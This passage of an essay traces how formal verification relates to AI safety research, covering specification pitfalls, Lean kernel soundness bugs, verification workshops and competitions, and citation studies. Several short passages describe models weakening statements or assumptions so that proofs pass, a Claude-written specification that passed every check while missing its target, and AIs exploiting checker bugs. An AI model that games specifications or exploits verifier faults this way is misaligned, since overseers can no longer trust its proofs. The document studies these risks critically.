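Some mistakes in formalising a statement are harmless because they make it false. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version cannot be proved. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural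 number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong step became provable.

The same thing can happen with a very ordinary program. Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that sorts a list of numbers and to prove that it works, with this specification:

each number in the output is at most as large as the next one.

A program that always returns an empty list meets it. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is one line long, and the kernel rightly accepts it. The author of the specification forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. Fixing this takes some care, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

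| Specification | An output it allows | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In order | an empty list | The numbers are gone |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 | The program made up its own numbers |
| In order, as long as the input, and with the same values appearing | 1, 1, 3 | One 3 has become a 1 |
| In order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 | Nothing |

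The missing condition is therefore

for every number v, count(v, output) = count(v, input).

This is enough for numbers, but not always for records. If a clinic sorts its patients by urgency, the specification allows the program to swap two equally urgent patients, although the clinic may want the one who arrived first to stay in front. The specification also sets no time limit, so a program that tried every possible order until it found a correct one would pass.

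Anyone who has sorted a list can find these gaps, but gaps are harder to find in a long statement. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics, and the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. Reading a statement is still usually far less work than reading its proof, so people can concentrate on the statement.

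Letting models write the specifications as well does not remove this work. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. On another benchmark, which tests formal descriptions of existing software, the leading models got nearly all of the syntax right but scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one case, Claude had to describe how a particular database keeps its copies consistent, and it essentially reproduced a specification from the paper that introduced the general method. The result passed every check but had little to do with the database. Training can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

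### Faults in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was not valid. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

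The kernel had not fully checked one kind of data type. The usual precaution against such faults is to run a separately written checker, but one of these, Nanoda, had also accepted the disproof, according to the computer security site Openwall (2026). Kumar had found a different fault in Nanoda and written a proof that exploited both faults (Lean, 2026). Lean's later release notes list more kernel faults, including one that let through a false proof that Nanoda also accepted.

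Lean can also have bugs outside its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem that appears in Lean as a checked result. The proof exploits a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text. The company's researchers found the bug while using a language model to review code.

None of this casts much doubt on the mathematics of that autumn. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on such a fault by accident, and anyone can run old proofs through a repaired kernel. The faults matter more if the model writing the proof would use any means to get it accepted. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that no amount of intelligence would help an AI prove something false, but this is true only if the checker has no faults. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases, because "AIs are really good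 at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." He proposes using several checkers, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them, and proving the checkers themselves correct. In an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), he said that two verified checkers existed and a third was on its way.

### What cheaper proofs change for AI safety

Developers can now hope to prove much more about the software around a model. A sandbox, a check on an agent's tool calls and the program that switches a power grid to its backup are all ordinary programs, and people can write down what each must never do. Cook suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under stated assumptions. The checkers of the 1980s could prove only consistency, and only for rules in a fixed format. Anthropic's safety argument relies partly on sandboxes,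 and the main obstacle to proving properties of these used to be the labour required, which is falling quickly.

Verifying the model inside the sandbox still requires a statement of what good behaviour is. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into logic usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof based on it may give false assurance. In one of those studies, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete its task safely. AI could also do some of the work of finding compact proofs about networks, but the guarantees would still be weak because of the apparently random noise in the weights.

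Galois's *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may stop being a race to repair each new vulnerability if engineers can prove that there are none. Such proofs would also remove many of the openings that a misbehaving AI could exploit. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) expects engineers to build technology around the parts they can verify, but warns that systems described as formally verified still have bugs.

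The most ambitious hope, which Tegmark and Omohundro already had in 2023, is to replace neural networks with verified programs wherever possible. This is more realistic now that proofs are easier to produce. A model can write a program and its proof once, and is not needed when the program runs. The model's goals then no longer matter, as long as the specification is right and the checker is sound. The Python interpreter shows that this can work for a fairly complicated program. It works less well for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising pedestrians or giving advice.

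Producing proofs quickly may help a little even with specifications. When a proof took years, people discovered a bad specification late, if at all. Now they can ask a model for the most useless program that still meets their specification, see what is wrong with it and add the condition they forgot, as in the sorting example. Somebody still has to recognise that the result is not what they wanted, which is easy when a sorting program returns an empty list but much harder when the result is medical advice that seems reasonable.

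## Workshops, competitions and funding: where the communities met, 2015 to 2026

Formal methods researchers and machine learning researchers have met regularly only since about 2018. In August 2017 they spent a week together at Schloss Dagstuhl, at a seminar for two communities that, according to Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Formal Methods* (2017), each had a long history and its own conferences and journals. Seven series of meetings followed, all attached to larger conferences:

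| Series | Host conference | Years | Organisers' main fields | Still running in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE, on AI safety engineering | SAFECOMP (computer safety) | 2018–2026 | Safety engineering | Yes |
| FoMLAS, on formal methods for autonomous systems that learn | CAV (verification) | 2018–2023 | Formal methods | Became part of SAIV |
| SafeAI | AAAI (general AI) | 2019–2023 | Safety engineering, verification, AI policy | Apparently not |
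| AISafety | IJCAI (general AI) | 2019–2024 | Same as SafeAI | No |
| WFVML, on formal verification of machine learning | ICML (machine learning) | 2022–2023 | Machine learning, verification | Apparently not |
| SAIV, the Symposium on AI Verification | CAV | 2024–2026 | Formal methods | Yes |
| VerifAI, on generative AI and verification | ICLR (machine learning) | 2025–2026 | Language models, programming languages | Yes |

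SAIV includes FoMLAS in its history, so its *2nd CfP* (2026) lists the 2026 meeting as the ninth, while the proceedings, *AI Verification* (2026), list it as the third. SAIV also absorbed a smaller workshop, WOLVERINE, which had drawn about 30 people to each session in 2023. SAIV is growing slowly, from 28 submissions in 2025 (Giacobbe and Lukina, *Preface*, 2026) to 34 in 2026.

Knowledge representation has no series of its own in the table. A few people who work on explicit logic took part as individuals. Nina Narodytska, who had helped develop sufficient reasons as explanations, chaired FoMLAS in at least four years, and Eleonora Giunchiglia, who had applied logical rules to road videos, spoke at SAIV in 2025. In 2026 SAIV opened a track for papers submitted to any of four logic conferences, including KR.

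### The workshop that mixed everyone

SafeAI had the widest range of people. Its organisers included Xiaowei Huang, who works on verifying neural networks, the safety engineer John McDermid, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. The call for the first edition, SafeAI (2019), listed safety standards and certification alongside reward hacking and scalable oversight, two typical concerns of machine learning safety. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

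The 2023 programme was just as mixed. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists a paper co-written by Stuart Russell on learning rewards from several teachers, and two papers on formal verification or tools for it. Russell also joined a panel on alignment, and a speaker from Siemens talked about driverless trains. The workshop received 48 submissions.

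Mostly the same people ran SafeAI and the AISafety workshop at IJCAI. AISafety received only 11 submissions in 2024, according to Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*. Both keynotes were about industry, one on certifying AI for aviation and the other on a French research programme. The workshop lists of IJCAI (2025) and IJCAI (2026) no longer include the series. The 2026 list does have separate workshops on safe agents, safe robots and the safety of AI-generated content, so interest in the subject continued. But people who care about one of these topics no longer have to hear talks on the others, and that exposure was much of SafeAI's value.

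### Counting the people in common

Comparing names gives a rough idea of how far the groups overlapped. The sample for verification consists of:

- the chairs of FoMLAS in 2019 and from 2021 to 2023, and its invited speakers in 2022 and 2023
- the chairs of SAIV from 2024 to 2026, and its invited speakers in 2025 and 2026
- the six invited speakers at WFVML in 2022, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who opened the 2023 edition.

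Without duplicates, that makes 33 people.

The machine learning safety sample comes from two December 2022 workshops at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. It consists of three panellists from the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety (Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh) and the six organisers of *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*. Bo Li took part in both, so the sample has eight people.

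Only Kolter is in both samples. If we exclude the second workshop because it dealt mainly with security, privacy and fairness, the overlap is zero out of three. These are small numbers from a single year, and a longer list of alignment researchers could change the result in either direction.

The count also leaves out people with other links to verification. Sadigh wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* with Seshia and Sastry. Huan Zhang, one of the six organisers, led the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, and Linyi Li, also an organiser, was on the programme committee of SAIV (2024). So four of the eight had some connection with verification. Kolter, Zhang and Linyi Li were connected to it through their work on robustness, which both communities recognise as their own subject.

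None of the 12 people who organised the SafeAI and AISafety workshops in 2019 and from 2021 to 2024 is among the 33 either. This count leaves out four people who joined in 2023 from a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. One of those four, Bettina Könighofer, had worked on shields with Alshiekh and Bloem. She also spoke at WOLVERINE that year, according to its *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* (2023).

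People who worry mainly about advanced AI set up their own meetings. The organisers of the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety believed it was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk, according to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022). FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, runs a series called the Alignment Workshop, which met in San Diego just before NeurIPS in December 2025.

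The word "verification" can mislead people who move between these communities. In May 2026 FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) for researchers in machine learning, cryptography and hardware security. There, verification meant letting outsiders check a developer's claims about an AI system, for instance with tamper-resistant hardware, whereas a formal methods researcher would have expected proofs about programs.

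### How the competition brought two groups together

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) probably did more than any of the workshops to bring formal methods and machine learning together, because researchers in both fields had to solve the same problems. It grew out of a 2019 AAAI symposium. Changliu Liu, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University organised the first competition in 2020.

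It relies on two file formats. ONNX, which comes from the machine learning industry, describes the network. VNN-LIB describes the property in a notation borrowed from constraint solvers. Pulina and Tacchella, who had verified the network with three hidden neurons in 2010, helped create VNN-LIB.

A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property. To check that f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) stays below 4 for every x between 0 and 1, the file asks for numbers x and y such that

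0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = f(x) and y ≥ 4.

Every tool reads the same two files, so a machine learning group can submit a network without knowing how any verifier works, and a solver group can test its tool without training a network.

VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* and the call for 2026 describe the procedure:

1. Anyone may propose a benchmark, which consists of networks, properties and a program that generates new test questions from a random number.
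2. The teams that enter tools vote on which benchmarks to use.
3. Each team chooses a type of cloud computer and finalises its tool.
4. The organisers run the tools and present the results at SAIV. Teams do not have to attend.

The computers cost the same to rent but have different hardware. Requiring everyone to use the same machine would favour one side, because tools from machine learning usually need graphics processors, while many solvers run on ordinary ones. Letting the teams choose the benchmarks is more questionable. They know the field best, but they also have a reason to vote for problems their own tools can handle, so a high score does not show how a tool would perform on networks outside the benchmarks.

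Machine learning researchers have done well under these rules. α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and 2022, when Zhang was a postdoctoral researcher with Kolter, and again in 2026. Formal methods researchers started the subject, so a winning tool that was built largely by people trained in machine learning, and that anyone in either field can now use, is better evidence of contact than a shared panel.

Participation has not grown much. Eleven teams competed in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2025. The number of benchmarks rose from 14 in 2023 to 25 in 2025, so about the same number of tools are now tested on many more kinds of problem. In January 2026 the organisers held a half-day session at AAAI to teach newcomers how to propose a benchmark or enter a tool.

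The community is small enough that organisers and competitors overlap. Stanley Bak and Johnson were the competition's general chairs. Johnson's group develops a verifier called NNV, and Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, came from Stony Brook University, where Bak works. Fixed rules and automatic scoring limit the risk of favouritism but do not bring in new people. If AI makes other strong tools as quick to write as Vibecheck was, more groups may enter.

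### Paying for joint work

Funders can do more than workshops to make the communities work together, because they can choose problems that neither side could solve alone. In 2017 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced its Assured Autonomy programme, which funded ways to establish that vehicles and other machines with learned parts are safe, both before use and while they operate. The programme partly funded the Boeing taxiing experiment by Fremont, Seshia and others. Taylor Johnson (2025) writes in *Neural Network Verification for Formally Verifying Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that it also partly funded NNV, and that partners in the car, aerospace and robotics industries have helped to evaluate these methods.

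A later DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), also supported NNV. Johnson's group puts neural networks inside behaviour trees, which roboticists use to organise a robot's decisions. In a drone, for example, an explicit rule might trigger a landing when the battery is low, while a network chooses the route the rest of the time. Verification has to cover both parts, since a network that keeps the drone over water could make the landing rule useless.

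In 2022 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on safety and trust in AI for people from machine learning, formal methods, programming languages and safety. In 2023 the foundation and Open Philanthropy opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, on which they planned to spend $20 million. The first awards, made that autumn, came to $10.9 million, which was more than the entire 2015 round but much less than the budget of ARIA's programme.

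The call required evidence that a whole system would be safe, including in conditions its designers had not foreseen. Because proofs for every possible input might be impossible, researchers could instead show safety under systematically generated, deliberately pessimistic conditions. This allowed for formal methods without requiring a proof from everyone. The projects ranged from reinforcement learning guided by formal specifications to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

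DARPA wanted assurance for particular kinds of machine, such as vehicles, a goal that suits formal methods. The science foundation's programme was open to a wider range of learned systems, so it was closer to the concerns of machine learning safety.

### What kept the groups apart

Scheduling was one obstacle to contact between the communities. SAIV met in Montreal on 22 and 23 July 2024, while ICML was taking place in Vienna, so nobody could attend both in full. According to WFVML (2024), a proposal for a further workshop at NeurIPS that year, formal verification and machine learning had limited contact because they had different audiences and therefore chose different conferences. SAIV lets people present work they have published elsewhere, but this helps only if they attend.

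Standards of judgement are harder to reconcile. In the abstract of her talk *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*, Urban says that much verification research went ahead with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community" and is often underappreciated there. She proposes that verification researchers make formal methods more appealing. The organisers of AIPV (2026), a workshop in Tokyo, describe a cultural gap, with disagreements about benchmarks, publication and how much rigour matters compared with experimental performance. Reviewers may disagree, for example, about whether a verifier that proves a property of a small network is real progress or a toy.

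The groups also had different systems in mind. Katz (2019), in *CFP*, the call for that year's FoMLAS, asked why a drone turned right and whether a car could ever accelerate towards a pedestrian. In *Formal methods + AI*, Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, gives medical devices, smart grids and autonomous vehicles as its main examples. It includes chatbots among the systems that affect human lives, but says that most proposed methods work only on relatively small models. Someone studying a language model in 2023 or 2024 would have found little they could use at these meetings.

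Careers probably reinforced the division, though the evidence is indirect. Johnson's recent funders include the US Air Force, the transport department and Toyota, all of which have practical reasons to care about vehicles. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. A verification researcher could have entered, but would have had to learn a different set of arguments first. Building a good verifier takes years of programming, for which academics often get little credit, so VNN-COMP now lets teams publish short papers about their tools and benchmarks. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, says a software verification competition inspired the idea.

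The systems the two groups study have recently become more alike. In a keynote at CAV in 2025, Corina Pasareanu of NASA Ames discussed ways to check explanations of how transformers work, and the use of steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state. The *announcement SAIV 2026* (Tětková, 2026) describes an invited talk on similar techniques. In the other direction, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose co-director Mykel Kochenderfer worked on aircraft collision avoidance and on Reluplex, invited Anthropic's head of safeguards to speak.

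Language-model researchers now have their own reason to learn about formal methods, since a proof checker can mark a model's answers automatically, which is useful for training. This may be why ICLR hosted VerifAI when WFVML apparently could not continue. The organisers of *VerifAI-2* (2026) included Armando Solar-Lezama, a programming languages researcher who gave the keynote at SAIV three months later. Alex Aiken, who had received one of the 2015 grants, co-wrote a paper for the workshop. But VerifAI is mostly about using language models for verification, which doesn't require researchers to verify the models themselves.

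## Who cited whom: the evidence from reference lists and citation studies

Reference lists are better evidence of whose work researchers went on to use than workshop programmes, which show only who attended. Software can also count thousands of these lists.

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) used citations to trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for terms typical of each side. They found 106,278 connectionist (neural network) publications and 65,522 symbolic ones. Other papers cited more connectionist than symbolic publications in the early years, more symbolic ones from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and have cited more connectionist ones since the mid-1990s.

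The totals depend heavily on the search terms. For example, a paper that predicts concrete strength with an artificial neural network counts as connectionist, even though its authors may have no opinion on how AI should work. The symbolic terms include "knowledge representation", "expert system" and "theorem prover", but not "formal verification", "model checking" or "temporal logic". The study therefore covers knowledge representation well but mostly misses formal methods.

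### What a co-citation map shows

Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 authors cited most often in a separate collection of 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". The map links authors by co-citation. Two works are co-cited when a third publication cites both. *Artificial Intelligence in Concrete Materials* (2022), which maps engineering research in this way, credits the measure to a 1973 paper by Henry Small.

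Five invented papers are enough to show how it works:

| Paper | Authors it cites |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hinton, LeCun, Vapnik |
| 2 | Hinton, LeCun |
| 3 | McCarthy, Newell |
| 4 | McCarthy, Newell, Dreyfus |
| 5 | McCarthy, Hinton |

Papers 1 and 2 both cite Hinton together with LeCun, so the link between those two is strong. A program then searches for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Here it would put Hinton, LeCun and Vapnik in one group and McCarthy, Newell and Dreyfus in the other. Each group has four co-citations inside it, and only paper 5 connects the two groups.

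The real map also fell into two clusters. According to *La revanche des neurones* (2018), the French text of the same study, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and David Rumelhart are at the centre of one, surrounded by other contributors to machine learning such as Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik. The other contains the founders of symbolic AI, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, along with people who worked on expert systems.

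The symbolic cluster also contains three critics of symbolic AI, Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Rodney Brooks, because people who write about symbolic AI tend to cite its critics too. A cluster therefore consists of people whom later writers discuss together, whether or not they agreed. The map also can't show who cited whom, since Hinton and LeCun would have a strong link even if neither had ever cited the other.

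So the map is good evidence that the literature on AI draws on two largely separate sets of authors. It provides no evidence about safety, and it leaves out papers on deep learning that never use the words "artificial intelligence".

### Looking for verification in maps of AI safety

There is no agreed list of AI safety papers to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, explains in *How we define AI safety* that it wrote its own definition because the field has no authoritative journal or accepted standard for what belongs to it. *AI safety* (2020), an early attempt to measure the field, searched for eleven areas, including fairness, privacy, reward hacking and safe exploration. Formal verification was not one of them, so the study could not have found much work on it.

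Later studies used several methods. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, started from groups of papers that cite one another. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted what three leading companies had published. Their results for the work closest to the older fields are:

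| Study | Papers | Work closest to formal methods or knowledge representation |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 in eight clusters | 781 (5%) in a cluster on testing and verifying learned systems, and 1,483 (10%) in one on extracting rules from networks |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383, from searches in November 2023 | About 10% present algorithms with proofs |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, January 2022 to July 2024 | 2 (3%) on "safety by design" |

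All of these percentages could be misleading. The cluster of 781 papers includes ordinary testing, and Toner and Acharya estimate that about a fifth of it has little to do with robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that the papers with proofs mostly approach safety as verification, but those papers include statistical error bounds and methods from control theory, which a formal methods researcher might not recognise as verification. "Safety by design" also covers MIRI's kind of theoretical research and human brain emulation. On the other hand, Delaney and colleagues put each paper in only one category, so they would probably have counted a proof of robustness under robustness.

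*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the label "formal methods" more strictly, only for studies that offer proof-style assurance as part of a safety case, and gives one study as its example.

The clusters are the most informative of these results, because they depend on what researchers cited and not only on how a reviewer labelled their papers. Toner and Acharya began with keywords such as "adversarial example", "interpretab*" (the asterisk allows any ending) and "corrigibility". They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers matched, then read samples of titles and abstracts to narrow these to eight. The cluster on verification was one of the eight, although none of the keywords were for verification or logic. It also contained some work on adversarial examples, but most papers on that subject were in a separate cluster of 4,406.

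*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in a ninth cluster rather than in either of those two. Toner and Acharya describe this cluster separately because little of it was technical. The other most-cited works there were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. The paper was meant to turn worries about advanced AI into practical machine learning problems, but in the citation data it was closer to popular books about the future than to research on verifying networks.

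### Conferences and forums that the counts leave out

A study can also miss the older fields because of the venues it covers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. None of the twelve specialises in verification or knowledge representation. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) found 181 papers on its subject. Their five most common venues were two on robotics, two on autonomous systems and agents, and one on formal methods, and none of these is among Roytburg and Miller's twelve. Someone who relied on those twelve conferences could easily conclude that almost nobody was applying formal methods to the safety of autonomous machines.

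Roytburg and Miller's method would still suit a study of the three communities. They counted joint papers instead of citations because a citation is an unreliable sign that anyone took in the work. In their network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. People in any field mostly work with colleagues nearby, so Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the researchers for comparison. In the real network, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The division was real, but by this measure it was smaller than 83.1% suggests.

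Academic databases also miss online forums. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI do what people intend, and only 707 preprints. A program sorted the texts into five groups by similarity of wording. The largest group, with 988 texts, covered the subject's conceptual and mathematical foundations, and most of its texts were on the forum. One would most expect to find logic in this part of machine learning safety, but a study of journals and conferences would largely miss it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out such forums.

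Even the estimated size of the field depends on what counts as safety research. Toner and Acharya put safety at perhaps less than 1% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts it at 2%, with about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. Prominent themes in those articles include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so someone who studies loss of control over AI would find much of this literature unfamiliar.

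### A small audit of references

Counts of whole fields cannot show what particular researchers did with earlier work. For that one has to open the documents, which needs a rule for sorting the references. The rule here goes by the subject of the cited work and ignores who employs its authors:

- A reference belongs to formal methods if it is about proving, checking or enforcing a stated property of a system.
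- It belongs to knowledge representation if it is about explicit descriptions that a program reasons with, including descriptions of actions for planning.

By this rule, at least 8 of the roughly 170 references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, or about 5%, come from the older fields. Six are on formal methods. Two of these cover the verified aircraft collision avoidance system and one covers traffic control. Another two are on reachability analysis, which can ensure that a system can always return to a safe region. The last is on model repair, which alters a trained model so that it has a required property. The remaining two references are McCarthy and Hayes on the frame problem and Weld and Etzioni's planning paper. A looser rule might add Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem, which uses logic but came out of research on long-term safety.

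Five percent is small but not negligible, especially for an agenda about machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's paper on the division within AI safety has 58 references, none of which meets either part of the rule. A count in the other direction could start with the manifesto by Delgrande and colleagues, which has more than 300 references.

Another way to use reference lists is to take a later document, find an earlier idea in formal methods or knowledge representation that it resembles or builds on, and check whether the later document gives credit. The documents discussed so far supply nine such pairs:

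| Later document | Its authors' main field | Earlier idea | Credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulina and Tacchella, 2010 | Formal methods | Gordon's verified learning agents | Yes |
| Russell and colleagues, 2016 | AI safety | Planning under safety constraints | Yes |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning | The frame problem | Yes |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | Formal methods | Gordon's proof that narrowing a safe plan keeps it safe | No |
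| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | Machine learning | Planning without side effects | No |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Machine learning | Planning without side effects | No |
| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | Knowledge representation | Planning without side effects | Not in the main text |
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | AI safety | Proof-carrying code | Yes |
| Hase and colleagues, 2024 | Machine learning | Belief revision | Yes |

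Researchers in machine learning and AI safety gave credit in four of their six cases, and researchers from the older fields did so in one of their three. If the references were missing only because machine learning ignored its neighbours, the older fields should have credited their own literature more often. The nine pairs therefore suggest that part of the neglect is ordinary forgetting, which also happens inside a field. They are far too few for a firm conclusion, and they are not a random sample, since each came up because something about it was already interesting.

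The credited ideas, which include the frame problem, proof-carrying code and belief revision, have settled names that people can search for, whereas the uncredited ideas never acquired them. For example, few people looking for ways to stop a learning agent from breaking vases would think to search for "dont-disturb".

### Why are there so few citations?

Low citation counts have at least four possible explanations. Researchers may not have known the older work, or may have known it but found that it did not apply to their systems. They may have used different words for the same ideas, or the ideas may be so familiar that nobody thinks to cite them.

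The last explanation is easy to overlook, because a successful idea can disappear from the literature on safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong that traces 18 research directions, gives a recent example. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research. The post's search found 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice throughout machine learning. In the same way, an author may write "specification" or "counterexample" without citing anyone. A reference list cannot show this kind of influence, though a search of the full text could. This explanation is implausible for the 1994 planning paper and for Gordon's proof, because neither became common knowledge.

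The most convincing explanation for the AI companies' neglect of this work is that it was irrelevant to theirs. Amodei and colleagues gave this reason when they wrote that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. Nine years later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still held that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave. Such statements are better evidence than a citation count because they come from people explaining their own choices.

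The companies also had commercial reasons. Delaney and colleagues expected that safety by design would do little to make current products more useful, so they thought companies might leave it to others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also found that corporate safety research was concentrated in testing, evaluation and alignment. Such incentives can keep a method out of a company's papers even if everyone there knows about it.

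A difference in standards of evidence may have had the same effect. Verifiers consider the worst case, while most machine learning experiments measure an average. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of the sampled papers on human feedback or the inner workings of neural networks evaluated the worst case. The sample was very small, and the full study is meant to cover at least 30 papers.

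But irrelevance cannot fully explain the lack of citations on side effects, because authors normally cite earlier work on a problem even when they solve it differently. Ignorance of that work is a more likely explanation, and unfamiliar vocabulary may have caused it.

Vocabulary also affects which papers researchers count. *Who Cares About Trust*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found papers that use the words "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" scattered across many unrelated clusters of AI research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed a proof about a neural network if only "verification" and "correctness" appeared there.

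So citation data can rule out some explanations for the neglect of a particular idea, but they can't show how much each explanation contributed across a whole field. Kirchner and colleagues have collected some of the material for a better test, 1,679 preprints on other AI topics that alignment papers cite. Sorting these by field would show where alignment researchers look for ideas outside their own subject. It would still miss most of the work on expert systems and planning, which appeared in journals and proceedings before researchers routinely posted preprints. To find out whether authors didn't know about earlier work or chose not to cite it, someone would have to ask them, as Olazaran did when he reconstructed the perceptron controversy.
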